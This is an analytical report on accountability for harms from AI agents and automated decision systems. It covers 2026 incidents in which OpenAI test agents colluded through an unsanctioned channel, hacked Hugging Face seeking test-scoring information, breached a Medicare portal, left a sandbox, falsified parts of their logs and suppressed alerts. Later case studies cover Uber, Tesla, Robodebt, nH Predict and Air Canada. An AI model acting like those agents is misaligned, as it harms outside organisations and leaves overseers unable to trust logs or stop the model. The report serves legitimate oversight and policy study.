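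Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions for the user to authorise, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. Anthropic's figures partly support the objection, since users did change how they supervised agents as they gained experience. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. These would help, but someone still has to read them carefully, and Mitchell and colleagues expect people's capacity to do so to decline. The third is that better-trained agents will not need supervision. Mitchell and colleagues call this an assumption about the future, and the incidents of 2026 suggest they are right.

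### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour, working on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned channel, and about 700 took part in the attack. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the test was scored.

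Those messages and files would take about 194 hours to read at ten seconds each. The agents produced them in roughly five days, or 120 hours, so one person reading day and night could not have kept up. The investigators, who also had some 1,300 very long transcripts of individual agents' work, couldn't read everything either, and delegated much of the analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents".

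They also found that, in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record. Anyone who plans to supervise agents by reviewing logs therefore needs a copy that the agents cannot alter.

California's attorney general later sued OpenAI, alleging that an agent left its sandbox during a training run on 20 September. According to the summary of this allegation in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two hours until human reviewers intervened. No court has tested the claim. If it is accurate, OpenAI's monitoring detected the problem, but the run was stopped too late. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 720 actions in two hours.

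FedScoop's opinion article *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance* argues that someone in every government agency must have the power to suspend an AI system. That power is necessary, but a person may be too slow to use it on an agent. It would be safer to have an alarm pause the agent automatically and a person decide whether to resume the run. Agents must also be unable to tamper with the alarm. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

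NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their systems also hacked into places they should not have.

### The Medicare portal in Australia

In June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, largely from emails and text messages the government released to parliament on 23 November.

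| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent accesses the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
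| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney | 109 |

The first 54 days were a failure of monitoring, because OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. The company then chose to wait another 29 days before contacting those affected. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it had since learned to inform people even when it has only partial information. The Australian government was also slow. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email.

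Kwon also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The possibility that a breach goes unnoticed is a serious weakness in any scheme of accountability for agents. A rejected applicant at least knows he was rejected, but Services Australia could not demand an explanation for a breach it did not know about.

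The inquiry was a forum in Bovens's sense because it could question OpenAI and judge its conduct. Kwon apologised, and the committee's chair called the incident "utterly unacceptable". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). The consequences are still uncertain. The government set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review and began considering whether the breach was illegal. It was also considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome. In December, an Information Age article described AI safety legislation in 2027 as more likely.

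Mandatory reporting would deal with the 29 days but not the 54, since a company cannot report what it has not detected. It would need to be combined with a duty to monitor.

Kwon suggested that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) argues instead that the public should not have to pay for protection against OpenAI's experiments. Kwon has a point about security, because a criminal might also have managed a breach that he described as "not super-sophisticated". But Services Australia did not choose to run the agent, which is a good reason for OpenAI to bear the cost of what the agent did.

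### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". The company said it was strengthening its controls on agents, testing them in more isolated environments and investing more in the ability to intervene quickly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Kwon told the Australian inquiry that the company would now notify affected parties immediately and monitor the training of new models more closely. One unnamed person told The Indian Express that an executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work in August (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*).

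The company is also searching its past tests, back to November 2025, for incidents it missed. It said publicly that AI models were helping to review about 50 petabytes of data, costing more than $500,000 a day. By October it had notified over 100 organisations. This is evidence that the company is making an effort, but also that its original monitoring missed a lot.

These descriptions are mostly OpenAI's own, and the 20 September incident is a reason for caution because it happened after a first round of what the company called security hardening. In more limited testimony to the inquiry, Anthropic's head of safeguards said the company was not aware of any incidents involving Australian government websites.

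### Who can make the companies explain themselves

METR's investigation gave outsiders an unusually close look at an incident, but on OpenAI's terms. The three researchers spent six days on site. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the scope and terms of the work, and the investigation did not cover its planned remedies. METR wrote that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report. It also admitted that, while drafting the report, it had considered whether the report might discourage companies from inviting researchers in again. OpenAI took part voluntarily, and METR could impose no consequence other than publicity.

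METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that the investigations would establish which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

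In September, OpenAI and Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. This could shorten the delay, since the evaluators would already be there when something went wrong. Whether this makes the companies accountable depends on what the evaluators may publish and whether a company can remove them. An evaluator who reports only to the company's executives is closer to an internal auditor than an outside one.

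Major AI companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, agreeing to develop AI responsibly. NPR still described it as nonbinding in mid-November. A company that ignores the accord may be embarrassed, but the accord gives nobody a legal right to an explanation.

State authorities have more power. A coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company for unfair competition and public nuisance. He alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had made only 27 incidents public. Not every loss of control necessarily led to a successful attack.

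Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that OpenAI allegedly answered Bonta's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had been open about the incidents and would keep sharing information with Bonta's office. The company also said the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified.

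If the case goes ahead, OpenAI will have to explain itself to a court that can impose penalties and order it to change how it tests agents. The penalties alone might not matter much. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, less than OpenAI says it spends in a day reviewing its old tests. But the court might count violations quite differently, and Bonta also wants OpenAI to repay money that people and organisations lost because of its practices.

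## Case reports of harm with a human formally in charge

It may take years to settle whether OpenAI must answer in court for what its agents did. Courts and official inquiries have already examined older failures of automated systems, and their records show who could have stopped the harm, what those people knew and who was held responsible. Of five such cases, two involve cars, and the others involve a welfare agency, a group of health insurance companies and an airline's chatbot.

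### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's data and cameras. The table is based on the NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

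| Seconds before impact | The system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not detected Herzberg | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an emergency and holds back braking for one second, with no alert | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
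| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer |

Uber had not designed the system to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. The system classified Herzberg at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded the record of her movements each time the classification changed. It therefore failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path.

Uber added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. The company relied on the operator to react in that second, but the system did not alert her. Even after the delay, the system would not brake hard, because Uber had ruled out emergency braking when it could only make a crash less severe, not prevent it. Uber had also turned off Volvo's automatic emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggest that its braking system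 might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

Vasquez could also have prevented the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting. But Vasquez was streaming a television show, and she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone.

Uber's managers had months to act before the crash. In autumn 2017 the company went from two operators per car to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but managers seldom checked the videos unless someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at Vasquez's videos before the crash. She had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving, the kind of uneventful work that Sterz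 and colleagues warned about.

The NTSB gave Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, Arizona's lax oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross there. The agency does not assign legal blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez but not Uber. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash, on undisclosed terms. The company said it regretted the crash, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. Uber later put a second operator back in its test cars and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

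Vasquez is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone, though people often cite her as one, because she had enough control to prevent the death. The stronger complaint is that Uber made her lapse more likely and more dangerous, yet only she faced a criminal charge.

### Benavides v. Tesla

Thirteen months later, another death involved a driver's phone and an inactive braking system. George McGee was driving his own Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a set of features that steer the car and control its speed. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

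The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts both sides agreed on before the trial. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked SUV, but it did not sound an alert or use its emergency brakes. Autopilot shut off 1.65 seconds before the crash and showed a visual alert, which was little use to McGee because he was reaching for the floor. He had pressed the accelerator to exceed Autopilot's 45 mph limit on that road, and the two sides disagreed about whether this had disabled the automatic braking.

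McGee admitted he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds of driving at that speed. He also said he had known that driving safely was his job. But he had believed the car would stop for a parked vehicle.

Tesla had earlier signs that McGee was a poor supervisor of Autopilot. In three months he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and resuming. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot. Tesla wrote in its manual that automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let him turn it on along an ordinary county road.

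In August 2025 a jury put the victims' losses at $129 million and found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, as The Express Tribune (2025) reported. Tesla's share came to about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee was not a defendant, so he does not have to pay his share under the verdict. The victims had sued him separately and settled, according to Fortune (2025).

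Lincoln Daily News' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* reports that Tesla repeatedly denied having key data about the crash, until a forensic expert hired by the plaintiffs found it. Tesla called the verdict wrong and said the plaintiffs had blamed the car although the driver had accepted responsibility from the first day. That argument has some force, because the plaintiffs' own experts conceded that McGee could have had the same crash without Autopilot.

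The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal (2026)). Tesla appealed, and in November it was still urging a federal appeals court to throw the verdict out, blaming the driver's recklessness (Curley (2026), *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The award is still not final, more than seven years after the crash.

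### Australia's Robodebt scheme

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated method to claim back welfare payments. The method, which needed no machine learning, divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. Her income for the year is A$13,000, which averages A$500 a fortnight. The system therefore treats her as having failed to report A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or A$6,500 in total, and can raise a debt against her.

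The law required the department to use what people had actually earned each fortnight. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that the way the scheme averaged income was neither accurate nor lawful.

Before the scheme, a department officer normally investigated such a mismatch, for example by asking the employer for pay records. Robodebt removed most of that checking and left it to the person who received the letter. People often had to find payslips and bank statements from several years earlier to disprove a debt, although the department had the power to demand those documents itself. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says this effectively reversed the burden of proof.

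Senior officials had plenty of time to intervene in the Robodebt scheme, and some had the information they needed. According to LSJ, a legal magazine, the social services department told the department designing the scheme in January and February 2015 that the law might have to change. The minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document in February mentioning the same problem. The Royal Commission found that the proposal that later went to Cabinet was misleading. The ministers with the most power to stop the scheme therefore did not get an accurate account of it, and the welfare recipients who knew their debts were wrong could not stop it themselves. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) recounts that the government kept the scheme going for almost three years after heavy public criticism began in late 2016.

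The scheme claimed A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people (Mortgage Business). The government collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them, an average of about A$2,000 each. In 2020 it agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement (The New Daily, 2023), most of it refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025 it agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million. Taxpayers bore these costs. The Australian Public Service Commission found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials had breached their code of conduct.

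The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. It recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review, and that independent experts be able to examine the algorithms. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who took the basic message to be that a human should have been in the loop. That would have helped only if the human asked for the payslips, because an officer who checked only the division of annual income into fortnights would have confirmed the same unlawful debts.

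### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

A dispute in the United States over care for older patients is about whether doctors actually make the decisions that an insurer says they make. A tool called nH Predict estimates how much care a patient needs after leaving hospital and gives a target date for discharge. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the insurer UnitedHealthcare, bought the company behind the tool in 2020.

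STAT, a health news outlet, described an 85-year-old woman in Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder. The nH Predict tool predicted that she would need 16.6 days in a nursing home. Her insurer, another company that used the tool, stopped paying on the 17th day, when she still could not dress herself without help. More than a year later, a judge ruled that the insurer owed her for over three more weeks of treatment. By then she had spent her savings on her care.

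STAT also reported, based on internal documents, that UnitedHealth managers set staff a goal of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted number of days (InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*). One per cent of 16.6 days is about four hours. If the goal applied to the average across many patients, staff could make exceptions, but they would have to offset each extra week for one patient with shorter stays for others.

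UnitedHealth says that the tool is only a guide and that doctors make the coverage decisions. Both this and STAT's account could be true. A doctor might sign every denial while staff under pressure to meet the target choose which cases reach her and when. Nobody could tell from her signature how much she knew about the patient. Similarly, when Cigna's doctors rejected a claim in 1.2 seconds, the rejection was not evidence that they had read the file.

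The estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91, and other patients or their families are suing UnitedHealth. They allege that the tool has a 90% error rate and that the company knew this (Wisconsin Law Journal, 2025). The complaint bases this figure on denials that patients contested and won, so, like the Medicare Advantage appeal figures, it is little evidence of how often other denials were wrong.

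In February 2025 the court dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and bad faith to continue, according to Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. The plaintiffs base their contract claim on a statement in the plan documents that clinicians would make coverage decisions (Chipman and Graham, 2026, *AI in insurance coverage decisions*). If they win, it will show that this promise of human control was specific enough for customers to enforce, unlike Google's 2018 principle.

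In March 2026 a judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records about whether it designed the technology to override doctors' judgement (Law360, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*). The case is still far from a verdict. At a hearing on 1 September, the court allowed the company to amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026).

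Some plaintiffs have died before the case was resolved. The cover page of UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), from February, lists Carol Clemens and William Hull as suing in their own names. By September, the company's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) listed their estates instead. Five of the eight plaintiffs are now the estates of patients.

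### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The smallest of the five disputes, over a few hundred Canadian dollars, produced the clearest ruling on who is responsible for an AI system. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page stating that they could not apply after travelling.

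Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the discount within days. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, an employee admitted that it contained "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt had reached a person who understood the mistake, and the complaint might help later customers, but Air Canada still refused the refund.

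In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". The tribunal understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot is part of the airline's website and that the airline is responsible for everything on the site.

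Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the tribunal did not need any. It found that the company had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02. The ruling does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would be hard to avoid in a similar case. Moffatt did not need a lawyer, but the process took 15 months from the first request for a refund.

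### Where the blame fell

| Case | Who could have stepped in | Information and time | Who gave an account | Who paid or was punished | Redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Vasquez; Uber's managers | Vasquez had a clear view and 2–4 seconds; managers had months of phone violations | NTSB, using Uber's data | Vasquez got probation; Uber settled | Private settlement with relatives |
| Tesla | McGee; Tesla | McGee had a clear view for about 11 seconds; Tesla had three months of recorded strikeouts | Both sides at trial | $243 million verdict against Tesla; McGee settled | Award under appeal |
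| Robodebt | Officials and ministers | Legal warnings from early 2015 and more than four years | Royal Commission | Taxpayers; 12 officials in breach of their code | Refunds, cancelled debts and compensation |
| nH Predict | Insurers' doctors and staff | Medical records, but allegedly a target to meet | UnitedHealth, partly under court order | Nobody yet in the class action | None yet in the class action; the woman in Wisconsin won her own case |
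| Air Canada | Staff who handled the complaint | A screenshot of the error and several months | An employee, then the tribunal | Air Canada | C$812.02 |

Of these cases, the Uber case is the only one in which a criminal court punished the person closest to the system. The Florida jury put most of the fault on the driver but ordered the manufacturer to pay damages. In the Robodebt and airline chatbot cases, the organisations were held responsible. The UnitedHealth case is undecided.

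Both drivers were distracted by a phone, and both could have prevented a death by watching the road. Their cases ended so differently largely because of who brought them and what the court could decide. Arizona's prosecutors charged only the driver with a crime, and because Uber settled, no jury compared its share of the fault with hers. In Florida, the victims sued the manufacturer, settled with the driver, and asked a jury to divide the responsibility.

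Records also mattered in these cases. The plaintiffs in the Tesla case could tell jurors about more than McGee's confession, partly because they had data that Tesla had denied having. Moffatt had a screenshot, but the patients suing UnitedHealth needed a court order to get internal documents, and it came more than two years after they sued.

In the Robodebt and Air Canada cases, no individual had approved the disputed output, so the organisation had nobody close to the error to blame. Air Canada blamed the chatbot. Uber could point to Vasquez, Tesla points to McGee, and UnitedHealth points to its doctors. This suggests that a human reviewer can make it easier for an organisation to avoid blame, although five such different cases cannot prove it. If UnitedHealth promised its customers that clinicians would decide, the doctors' role might instead make the company liable.

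Vasquez and McGee, the people closest to the harm in the two car crashes, had only seconds to react. Uber and Tesla already had months of evidence that operators or drivers were not paying attention, and someone at either company could have acted on it.

### Why these cases cannot give a failure rate

These cases became known because something went wrong and somebody pursued it, so they can show how oversight fails but not how often. Uber's test cars had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, but the crash record does not show how often operators on those trips prevented an accident by taking over, and people rarely investigate accidents that were avoided.

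Failures can also stay hidden. Lawsuits over Tesla crashes are often dismissed or settled and rarely reach a jury, according to Fortune. Other Air Canada customers may have read the same wrong answer and paid the full fare, but few people would spend 15 months pursuing C$650.

Settlements can also obscure who takes the blame. When a company pays a family privately and a court convicts the operator, the public record contains the conviction but not the payment. A collection of court judgments could therefore understate how often organisations pay.
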